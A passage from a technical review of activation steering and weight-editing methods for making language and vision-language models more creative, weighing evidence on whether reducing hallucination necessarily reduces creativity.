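The visual fidelity score may miss such errors, because it depends on how completely an answer covers the checklist for its images. Five imaginary books would not lower the score unless they contradicted an item on the list. This could explain why fidelity rose slightly on all three models even though the vector comes from answers with invented objects. Even after this rise, the steered Qwen-VL scores 6.25, below the 7.12 that Fang and colleagues report for Qwen2-VL-7B, a later model from the same family.

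A longer answer can also cover more points. The creative answer about the room has about 290 words and the faithful one 150. For a travel journal about the northern lights, the creative version has about 400 words and the faithful one 180. Yuan and colleagues report no answer lengths for Creation-MMBench, so it is unclear how much longer the creative answers are than the unsteered ones. Length could also raise the reward. In Fang and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.0 Pro was the only model to beat GPT-4o and also wrote the longest answers, averaging 718 tokens to GPT-4o's 497. Limiting steered and unsteered answers to the same length would show whether GPT-4o still favoured the steered ones.

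### An early creativity vector for text

Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models to Evaluate and Amplify Creativity*, built a creativity vector for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a text-only model. (The lead author is not the Olson who led the work on the DAT.) They had GPT-4o rewrite 500 creative writing prompts to remove what made them creative. They then subtracted Llama 3's average hidden state for the uncreative prompts from its average for the creative ones, scaled the result to a length of 1 and added it at layer 8 with a strength of 3.

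Unlike FlexAC's vector, this one has no connection with hallucination, but it may represent eventful stories as much as original ones. In one pair of prompts, the creative version asks for a news story about a space tanker that crashes and spills its cargo, while in the uncreative version the tanker arrives without incident. Other uncreative prompts add that an interrogation reveals nothing interesting or that everything goes as planned.

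The example output fits that reading. The prompt describes people who follow the advice of a Magic Eight Ball, a fortune-telling toy, while nothing significant happens. Without steering, the model commented on the idea and asked the user a question. With the vector, it wrote a scene in which a "grizzled survivor" asks whether the group will find salvation. The scene is livelier, but it doesn't follow the instruction that nothing significant should happen.

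Olson and colleagues compared stories written with and without the vector. A human annotator and the larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 both appear to have picked the steered story as more creative in over 70% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The hidden states of steered stories were also more similar to the vector, but this is weak evidence, since adding a vector to a hidden state normally makes the two more similar.

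Strong creative steering can also make text incoherent. In *Creative Collision*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) steered a 14-billion-parameter text model with vectors from screenplays of films by Steven Spielberg and Martin Scorsese. They measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to the unsteered model. At high strengths, perplexity reached about 28 with only the Spielberg vector and 20 with only the Scorsese vector, but stayed at 8 or 9 for some mixtures of the two. They attribute the difference partly to length, since an equal mixture is only 0.8 times as long as either vector. Anyone comparing creative vectors therefore has to check whether one is steering the model more strongly than another.

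### Better word lists, but little transfer

The most thorough test of creative steering comes from Schapiro and colleagues, who used activation steering as a point of comparison for their own method, CreativityNeuro. Their method changes the model's weights instead of its hidden states. It runs the model on ten creative prompts and ten ordinary ones, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", and scores the importance of each weight w on each set:

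importance = sum over all tokens of |w| × size of the input that w multiplies

It then selects the weights that rank in the top few percent on the creative prompts but not on the ordinary ones, and strengthens them:

w′ = (1 + α)w

If α is 0.5, a selected weight of 0.4 becomes 0.6. CreativityNeuro needs no gradient-based training, but it is not training-free as defined here because it updates weights.

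For the activation steering, Schapiro and colleagues had each model write word lists for the DAT. The steering vector was the average hidden state for the best-scoring quarter of lists minus that for the worst quarter. They tested six text models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and converted the scores to percentiles of human performance:

| Method | Average human percentile on the DAT |
|---|---|
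| CreativityNeuro | 94.1 |
| Activation steering, from scored lists | 93.9 |
| Prompting | 87.9 |
| Activation steering, from prompts only | 87.8 |

The two best results are effectively equal, especially since the researchers chose the settings for both by their DAT scores. The last row matters more to anyone who wants to steer without collecting data. When Schapiro and colleagues built the vector from creative and ordinary prompts, with no scored examples, it did no better than putting creative examples in the prompt. FlexAC falls between these two versions because it uses the model's own answers, but nobody scored them for creativity.

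Schapiro and colleagues then used two longer tasks. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and the other task asks for a new game-show challenge. For each combination of model, task and method, 30 people rated ordinary and steered answers without knowing which were which. Half of the 720 raters judged activation steering and half judged CreativityNeuro.

CreativityNeuro raised originality by an average of 0.36 standard deviations on the alternative uses task and 0.40 on the game-show challenges. With an effect of 0.36, a randomly chosen steered answer would be rated more original than an unsteered one about 60% of the time. Usefulness ratings fell on the alternative uses task. Even without steering, more original uses tended to be rated less useful, with a correlation of −0.49. Activation steering did not reliably improve results on either task, although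 it had matched CreativityNeuro on the DAT.

The failure may come more from the vector's source than from activation steering in general. A vector that separates good word lists from bad ones could represent a habit of jumping between topics, which would help with word lists but not with designing a game. CreativityNeuro could also draw on prompts about storytelling and problem-solving. FlexAC's vector, which comes from descriptions of photographs, improved rewards on stories and journals, so it did transfer to a different kind of writing. But GPT-4o judged that writing, and the task-specific vectors may have come from GPT-4o's own texts. Human ratings of FlexAC cover only the lists of unrelated nouns.

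These studies also differ on where in the model steering toward creativity works best. Olson and colleagues steered a quarter of the way through their model, Yuan and colleagues near the middle, and Schapiro and colleagues in the last 30% of layers. These choices don't contradict one another, because the models and vectors differ, but they give little support to the idea that a single region controls creativity.

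### More original answers and more varied answers

A model can give more imaginative answers while still giving everyone the same one. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) distinguishes between one model repeating itself and different models producing similar answers. Such repetition may not matter to a parent who wants one bedtime story, but it will matter to a company that asks for 20 slogans. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) treats convergence on predictable ideas as the main way models fail at creative writing and brainstorming.

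A fixed vector might be expected to reduce diversity because it pushes every hidden state in the same direction. For example, the states (4, 3) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0.28. Adding (4, 0) to both gives (8, 3) and (8, −3), which have a cosine of 0.75. The distance between them is still 6, but restoring their original lengths, as FlexAC does, reduces it to 3.5. *Test-time Diverse Reasoning by Riemannian Activation Steering* (2025) similarly argues that single fixed vectors confine outputs to narrow kinds of behaviour, and computes a different vector for each of several answers.

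Hidden states can become more similar without the text becoming more similar. If adding the vector lowers the scores of a model's favourite words, the model becomes more likely to choose others. This seems to have happened in tests by Schapiro and colleagues. On the DAT, activation steering reduced the share of words that came from each model's ten favourites from 25.5% to 18.9%. It also raised the entropy of the vocabulary by 0.40, which is like drawing on a vocabulary about 1.5 times as large (e^0.40 ≈ 1.5). CreativityNeuro had a larger effect, reducing the share to 15.3% and raising entropy by 0.59.

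For the longer tasks, they measured the average similarity between answers:

| Reduction in similarity | Activation steering | CreativityNeuro |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses, same model | 6.6% | 2.4% |
| Alternative uses, different models | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Game-show challenges, same model | 3.0% | 5.5% |
| Game-show challenges, different models | 2.5% | 6.3% |

On the alternative uses task, activation steering increased the variety of answers more than CreativityNeuro did, but only CreativityNeuro reliably increased how original people rated the answers. Greater variety is therefore poor evidence of greater originality, or the reverse.

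*Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) also found that steering generally increased variety in text generated for languages with little training data, most clearly in smaller models with no examples in the prompt. Its vectors steered towards quality or the target language, so greater variety can be a side effect. It is not guaranteed, though. Olson and colleagues describe their steered stories as far more diverse than the unsteered ones, but they judged this by inspection. Their appendix includes four stories about an ordinary town, each steered at a different layer, and all four take place in a Midwestern town called Oakdale.

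No one seems to have published measurements of how a steering vector affects variety in vision-language models' output. Yuan and colleagues report none for FlexAC. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026), which generates funny captions by giving models several roles to play, uses two suitable measures, the share of word sequences that are unique and the share of caption pairs in which one caption does not imply the other. On one set of images, its method scored 91.5% on the second measure, while the least varied of the four alternatives scored 51.5%. Yuan and colleagues could apply both measures to several FlexAC answers for each image, and to noun lists from different photographs.

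### The missing comparisons with prompting and temperature

The simplest alternative to a creative vector is an instruction to be more creative. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) always includes prompting as a baseline because it is simple and flexible. The same comparison would be reasonable for FlexAC, because Yuan and colleagues obtained their hallucinated descriptions partly by telling the model to include imagined objects, so it could already invent on request. They do not report how the unsteered model performs on creative tasks when given a similar instruction.

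The Creation-MMBench results partly address this concern. Its requests already assign a role, such as a renowned prose writer, and most are more than 500 tokens long with their instructions. The reward of +10.92 was therefore measured with detailed creative prompts already in place. VDAT's prompt is much simpler, and rewording it might be enough to stop a model from listing objects in the picture.

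Temperature is the other obvious comparison. It controls how evenly the software spreads probability over the possible next words:

probability of word i ∝ exp(scoreᵢ / T)

Raising the temperature makes a model's word choices more random without a vector or access to hidden states. If two words have scores of 3 and 2, the first gets 73% of the probability at a temperature of 1 and 62% at 2. The added randomness affects every word, including those that have to be right. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) drew 15 answers at each of six temperatures from 0.2 to 2.0 and found that higher temperatures gave more varied answers. Thinking in a mixture of languages at a temperature of 1.0 produced about as much variety as thinking in English at 2.0, and combining the two changes produced more than either alone. A steering vector might combine with temperature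 in the same way, but FlexAC's tests did not vary the temperature.

Schapiro and colleagues compared steering with temperature and other sampling settings on the DAT, and steering with a vector built from scored lists did better. That result covers text models and a vector built for the test, so it doesn't establish that FlexAC would beat those settings on images. The released code, *Flexible-Association-Control*, has separate scripts for the unsteered Qwen-VL and for FlexAC, so that comparison would be fairly easy to run. In a fair test, the prompt, temperature and steering strength would be chosen on one set of images and compared on another, with people judging answers of similar length.

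## Whether grounding and creativity lie on one axis

Yuan and colleagues write that vision-language models face "an inherent trade-off between faithfulness and creativity". FlexAC treats this trade-off as a single direction, so reducing hallucination also makes a model somewhat less creative, and some accuracy is lost when creativity increases.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim can mean at least three things:

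- **Correlation:** models or settings that score higher on creativity also hallucinate more.
- **Shared control:** one steering vector moves both scores, raising them when added and lowering them when subtracted.
- **Unavoidable trade-off:** no change to a model can reduce hallucination and increase creativity at the same time.

The trade-off between hallucination and creativity can be avoidable even when one vector controls both. Suppose that small changes to the hidden state affect both scores linearly. Let a be the direction that raises hallucination fastest and b the direction that raises creativity fastest. A change v then alters hallucination by a · v and creativity by b · v. If a is (1, 0) and b is (0.8, 0.6), adding (1, 0) raises hallucination by 1 and creativity by 0.8, as if both lay on a single axis. But adding (−1, 2) lowers hallucination by 1 and raises creativity by 0.4. Some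 change that lowers hallucination and raises creativity exists unless a and b point in exactly the same direction. Adding and subtracting one vector, as FlexAC does, cannot show whether such a change exists.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues for the strongest version of the single-axis view, on the grounds that the mechanisms that produce original text also produce plausible falsehoods. It points out that models tuned for factual accuracy predict creative text less well, while models tuned for storytelling make more factual errors. This evidence covers only the tuning methods people have tried, and a better method might avoid the tradeoff.

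*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) treats a mathematical version of this question, contrasting consistency (producing only valid outputs) with breadth (covering all the valid outputs that were not in the training data). One well-known algorithm eventually becomes consistent but loses breadth in the process. *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation* (2026) derives further impossibility results and concludes that a model learning with breadth can minimise hallucination but not eliminate it. These results concern perfect consistency. A model that invents an object in half of its captions is far from that limit and may have room to improve both consistency and breadth.

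### Scores that rise and fall together

FlexAC supports shared control by showing that CHAIR and VDAT rose together as steering strength increased. HA-DPO, which retrains the model instead of using a steering vector, provides separate evidence of a correlation. It reduced hallucination in LLaVA-1.5's captions but also lowered the model's VDAT score by 1.8 points. Its reward on Creation-MMBench was −26.41, equivalent to 53 more "somewhat worse" verdicts than "somewhat better" ones per 100 comparisons.

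VCD looks like a counterexample, since Leng and colleagues designed it to reduce hallucination and it still earned positive rewards on two models. But it did not reduce hallucination on those models. CHAIR-S stayed at about 51% on LLaVA-1.5 and rose from 32.6% to 36.6% on DeepSeek-VL2-tiny. The pattern is clearer with all seven of Yuan and colleagues' comparisons, ordered by their effect on CHAIR-I:

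| Model | Method | CHAIR-I | Caption length | Visual fidelity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | HA-DPO | −3.9 | −9.0 | −0.48 | −26.41 |
| Qwen-VL | VCD | −1.3 | −3.4 | −0.05 | −3.86 |
| Qwen-VL | VAF | −0.8 | −3.2 | −0.04 | −1.63 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VAF | −0.6 | −1.2 | −0.02 | −5.86 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | VAF | 0.0 | About −2 | +0.14 | −0.39 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | VCD | +1.2 | +1.6 | +0.24 | +2.00 |
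| DeepSeek-VL2-tiny | VCD | +2.1 | +7.2 | +0.30 | +4.80 |

(All columns show changes from the unsteered model.)

Methods that increased hallucination in captions also tended to receive higher rewards for creative writing, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Seven comparisons on three models is a small sample, but it supports a correlation.

However, visual fidelity also rose with hallucination, and the order was the same. If these methods were moving the models from grounding towards creativity, fidelity should have fallen. Length is a simpler explanation, since longer answers can raise hallucination, fidelity and reward together. The table gives lengths only for captions, so this explanation assumes that the creative answers changed length in the same way.

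The same explanation may apply to the rise in Qwen-VL's fidelity in FlexAC's creative setting, which would otherwise be evidence against a trade-off. Fidelity did fall on professional writing, from 5.58 to 5.43.

### Counting distinct correct answers

He, Zhang and Cheng (2025), in *Shakespearean Sparks*, looked for a trade-off inside four text-only LLaMA models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Their framework, HCL (Hallucination and Creativity across Layers), makes a model answer from an intermediate layer instead of the last one. At each layer, the model answers the same question 50 times. The questions come from two collections of factual questions, and each has at least three accepted answers. The two scores are

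hallucination = wrong answers / all answers

creativity = number of distinct groups of correct answers

Two correct answers belong to the same group if their embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. If 30 of the 50 answers are correct and fall into two groups, hallucination is 40% and creativity is 2.

When He and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, the 8-billion-parameter model's creativity and hallucination scores both rose. Larger models tended to score higher on both measures, and the largest scored highest on both. The researchers conclude that creativity comes with hallucination.

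This definition of creativity is very narrow, as they acknowledge. It could count "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" as two creative answers to the same question. The effect of temperature can also be explained without a shared mechanism of association. The result shows that randomness increases both variety and errors, but a steering vector need not work by adding randomness.

He and colleagues also combined the scores to find the layer with the best balance:

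balance = 0.5 × creativity (rescaled to 0–1) + 0.5 × (1 − hallucination)

The best layer was 4 in the smallest and largest models, 8 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 30 in the 8-billion-parameter one. The best layer did not necessarily improve both creativity and accuracy, because a layer can score well on this measure of balance by gaining more in creativity than it loses in accuracy.

### Creative weights and exam questions

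Schapiro and colleagues asked whether the weights that CreativityNeuro strengthens are separate from those a model needs for factual questions. They tested each of their six text models five times on 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Strengthening the creative weights lowered accuracy by an average of 3.13 percentage points, or about 470 fewer correct answers out of 15,000.

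They then tried to protect factual ability by running each model on 20 MMLU questions, finding the weights that mattered most for those questions, and leaving those weights unchanged. This roughly halved the number of weights they edited. If divergent thinking and factual reasoning used separate weights, accuracy should have recovered. Instead it fell by a further 0.71 points, while the average DAT score rose by 1.33 percentile points. They conclude that the two abilities are "non-separable in weight space".

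Oddly, sparing the weights MMLU supposedly depends on made MMLU scores worse, possibly because the importance score does not find the weights that matter. Schapiro and colleagues say that the entanglement may be an artefact of their technique. One method's failure to separate two abilities is limited evidence that they cannot be separated. A wrong exam answer is also a different kind of error from describing an object that is not in a picture.

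The human ratings in the CreativityNeuro study bear more directly on whether a trade-off is unavoidable. Among unsteered answers to the alternative uses task, more surprising uses tended to be less useful (correlation −0.64). The range of combinations of originality, surprise and usefulness that the answers achieved was 15.2% larger with CreativityNeuro, as one would expect if steering improved the available trade-offs, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18).

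### Methods against hallucination with opposite effects

If reducing hallucination always reduced creativity, every successful method against hallucination should have that cost. Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three such methods on text models with 1 to 70 billion parameters:

- **Chain of verification (CoVe):** the model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft.
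- **Decoding by contrasting layers (DoLa):** the software favours words whose probability grows between an early layer and the last one.
- **Retrieval:** the software adds relevant documents to the prompt.

They used two creative tasks. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems and adds up to five constraints on how a program may solve them. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a model's program that do not appear in about 30 human solutions. CS4 asks for stories that satisfy between 7 and 39 constraints, and its diversity score rises with the share of word sequences that do not repeat. The changes from the unmodified models were as follows:

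| Method | NeoCoder, divergent score | CS4, diversity |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% (LLaMA 1B); +2% to +4% (LLaMA 8B, Qwen-Coder 7B); −3% to +2% (Mistral 7B) | +5% to +8% (LLaMA 1B and 8B); about +2% (Mistral 7B) |
| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | Down to −8% (LLaMA 1B); −3% to −2% (LLaMA 8B, Mistral 7B) |
| Retrieval | −5% to +3% | Not tested |

None of the methods had much effect on whether the models solved the tasks correctly within the constraints. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that checking questions lead a model to explore alternatives instead of settling on its first idea. They think retrieval had little effect because the documents did not suit the problems.

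These results count against a general rule that methods for reducing hallucination make models less creative. They are weaker evidence that one method can both reduce hallucination and increase creativity, because Banerjee and colleagues did not measure hallucination in their own tests. NeoCoder's divergent score also includes programs that do not work, so a made-up technique could count as novel.

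DoLa's effect led them to look for creativity in particular layers. Leaving aside a filter that removes improbable words, DoLa scores each word x as

score(x) = log P_final(x) − log P_early(x)

Suppose the last layer gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5 and "Sydney" 0.4, while the early layer gives them 0.1 and 0.4. Subtracting the early layer's log probabilities from the last layer's gives "Canberra" a score of log 5, or about 1.6, and "Sydney" a score of 0. The subtraction penalises whatever already had a high probability in the early layer, and Banerjee and colleagues suspected that this included unusual ideas.

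To test this, the researchers trained simple classifiers on attention heads to predict whether a program would be divergent, using only programs that were correct and met the constraints. Early layers predicted this better than late ones. The researchers then modified DoLa to favour words predicted by the five most predictive layers and penalise those from the five least predictive. Divergent scores rose in LLaMA and Qwen-Coder, with no loss of correctness. Because the modified method keeps DoLa's original contrast, using it is close to trying to improve factuality and creativity together, but the researchers again did not check factuality. The classifiers also did not transfer well between models, since those trained on LLaMA's programs did not help Qwen-Coder.

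### Novelty that the prompt allows

*Is Imagination Derived from Hallucination?* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 79 text models on the same 80 prompts, such as improvising a repair with a fixed set of tools or writing a story that respects a list of facts. Software scored each answer for both imagination, meaning novelty that the prompt permits, and hallucination, meaning content that the prompt does not support.

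Tang and colleagues compared seven types of imagination with nine types of hallucination under three scoring rules, which gave 189 correlations. Only 23 passed all their statistical checks, and 22 of those were negative. On each of the 55 prompts with enough variation to analyse, models that scored higher on imagination tended to hallucinate less, with a median correlation of −0.63. They conclude that imagination does not derive from hallucination.

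Part of this result follows from the definitions. Under one of the scoring rules,

imagination = novelty × compliance

where compliance runs from 0 to 1. An answer that uses a forbidden tool loses imagination points, and the same mistake can count as hallucination. When two people rated the answers, the correlation between the two qualities was −0.14, compared with −0.41 for the software. The software's correlation also shrank to −0.09 after the researchers controlled for the models' general ability, although their measure of ability relied partly on imagination scores and may have removed too much.

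Tang and colleagues also compare different models, whereas FlexAC changes one model at a time. For example, steering might raise a weak model's creativity from 40 to 50 and its hallucination rate from 30% to 40%, and raise a strong model's creativity from 60 to 70 and its hallucination rate from 10% to 20%. Creativity and hallucination rise together within each model, yet the strong model is better on both measures. Tang and colleagues' results are evidence against a positive correlation across models, but they don't show whether one vector controls both qualities within a model.

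### Do CHAIR and VDAT measure the same departure?

A model's CHAIR score rises when it mentions objects that are not in the picture, and the VDAT task is to name such objects. A vector that only weakened the image's influence would raise both scores without making the model more imaginative, because captions would contain more absent objects and word lists would contain fewer present ones. The joint rise in CHAIR and VDAT may therefore come partly from how the tests work.

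The two tests also involve different kinds of association. A model that adds a vase to its description of a photographed dining table is following a typical association, which belongs to convergent thinking in the psychological distinction that Yuan and colleagues use. VDAT would give "vase" a low score for that photograph because the two are closely related. Adding FlexAC's vector raised VDAT scores, whereas a vector that only strengthened the associations behind common hallucinations should have lowered them. The increase fits better with a general move away from the image. Alternatively, the hallucinated descriptions may have contained more remote ideas, since Yuan and colleagues had asked the model to imagine objects.

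Creation-MMBench is less vulnerable to this problem because a list of unrelated objects would make a poor story. But nobody has counted unwanted inventions in the same answers that FlexAC's rewards were based on, so the benchmark cannot show how much accuracy was lost with each gain in creativity.

FlexAC's design also departs from a strict single axis. If one direction controlled all creative work, a user would only need to change the steering strength α from task to task. Yuan and colleagues add task-specific vectors because they regard association as multidimensional. A task vector parallel to the general one would only do what a larger α could do. If it points in a different direction, part of it might increase creativity without increasing hallucination. Researchers could easily test this by measuring CHAIR with only a task vector applied.

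### Knowing invention and mistaken perception

Research on text models gives some reason to distinguish falsehoods produced on request from unintended errors, but deliberate invention and mistaken perception could still share a process.

In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) compared true answers, mistakes and deliberate lies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The model's hidden states differed across the three, especially in deeper layers, and the states for mistakes were generally closer to those for true answers than the states for lies were. Switching off 12 of the model's 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of ordinary mistakes. However, the model rarely got the test questions wrong, so the result provides little evidence about whether the same heads also contribute to mistakes.

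Role-playing may be closer to fiction than lying is. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained one classifier to detect true statements and another to separate claims that people in a character's era believed from claims they thought false. The two classifiers' directions were almost at right angles. Adopting a character's beliefs therefore seems to involve more than moving away from the truth, although such classifiers may partly detect how plausible a statement sounds.

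Mistaken perception may have more than one cause. Wu and colleagues removed the component for guessing from REVIS's visual vector, and the vector still reduced hallucination. This suggests that grounding can improve without directly suppressing guessing, at least at the steered layer. Nobody has tested how REVIS affects creative writing.

Even when one vector moves two behaviours, it may not represent the cause of either. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in a text model's hidden states that perfectly separated real entities from fake ones, but steering along it barely changed whether the model made things up. Steering along a refusal direction did change this, although that direction was poor at detecting fake entities. Across four models, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.12 to 0.20. Similarly, FlexAC's vector may change a more general tendency,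 such as how readily a model elaborates, which would affect both captions and stories.

### An experiment to separate them

A direct test would use two vectors built for the same vision-language model. The error vector, e, would come from pairs of ordinary captions in which only one mentions, by mistake, an object that isn't in the picture. The creative vector, c, would come from pairs of stories about the same photographs, in which human readers found one more original and neither misdescribes the picture. The two texts in each pair should be the same length.

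If one axis governs both grounding and creativity, e and c should be nearly parallel. Noise also lowers the cosine between two vectors, so the researchers should compare the cosine between e and c with the cosine between two error vectors built from separate halves of the captions. They would then use REVIS's projection to remove from e its component along c, and from c its component along e, leaving e′ and c′.

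After choosing steering strengths on one set of photographs, they would test the vectors on another. They would score captions for invented objects and coverage at a fixed length. People would rate the stories for originality and mark any statement that misdescribed the picture. The two hypotheses predict different results:

| Change to the model | If one axis governs both | If the two are separable |
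|---|---|---|
| Subtract e′ | Little change in captions | Fewer invented objects, with stories as original as before |
| Add c′ | Little change in stories | More original stories, with no more errors in captions |
| Subtract e′ and add c′ | No joint improvement | Fewer invented objects and more original stories |

Grounding and creativity could also share one component while each has a separate component of its own. Requests that need both accuracy and invention, such as describing a client's room and then writing the client's thoughts, would test whether the combined change works within a single answer. If it did, the trade-off would be avoidable for that model, though a failure would not rule out another direction.
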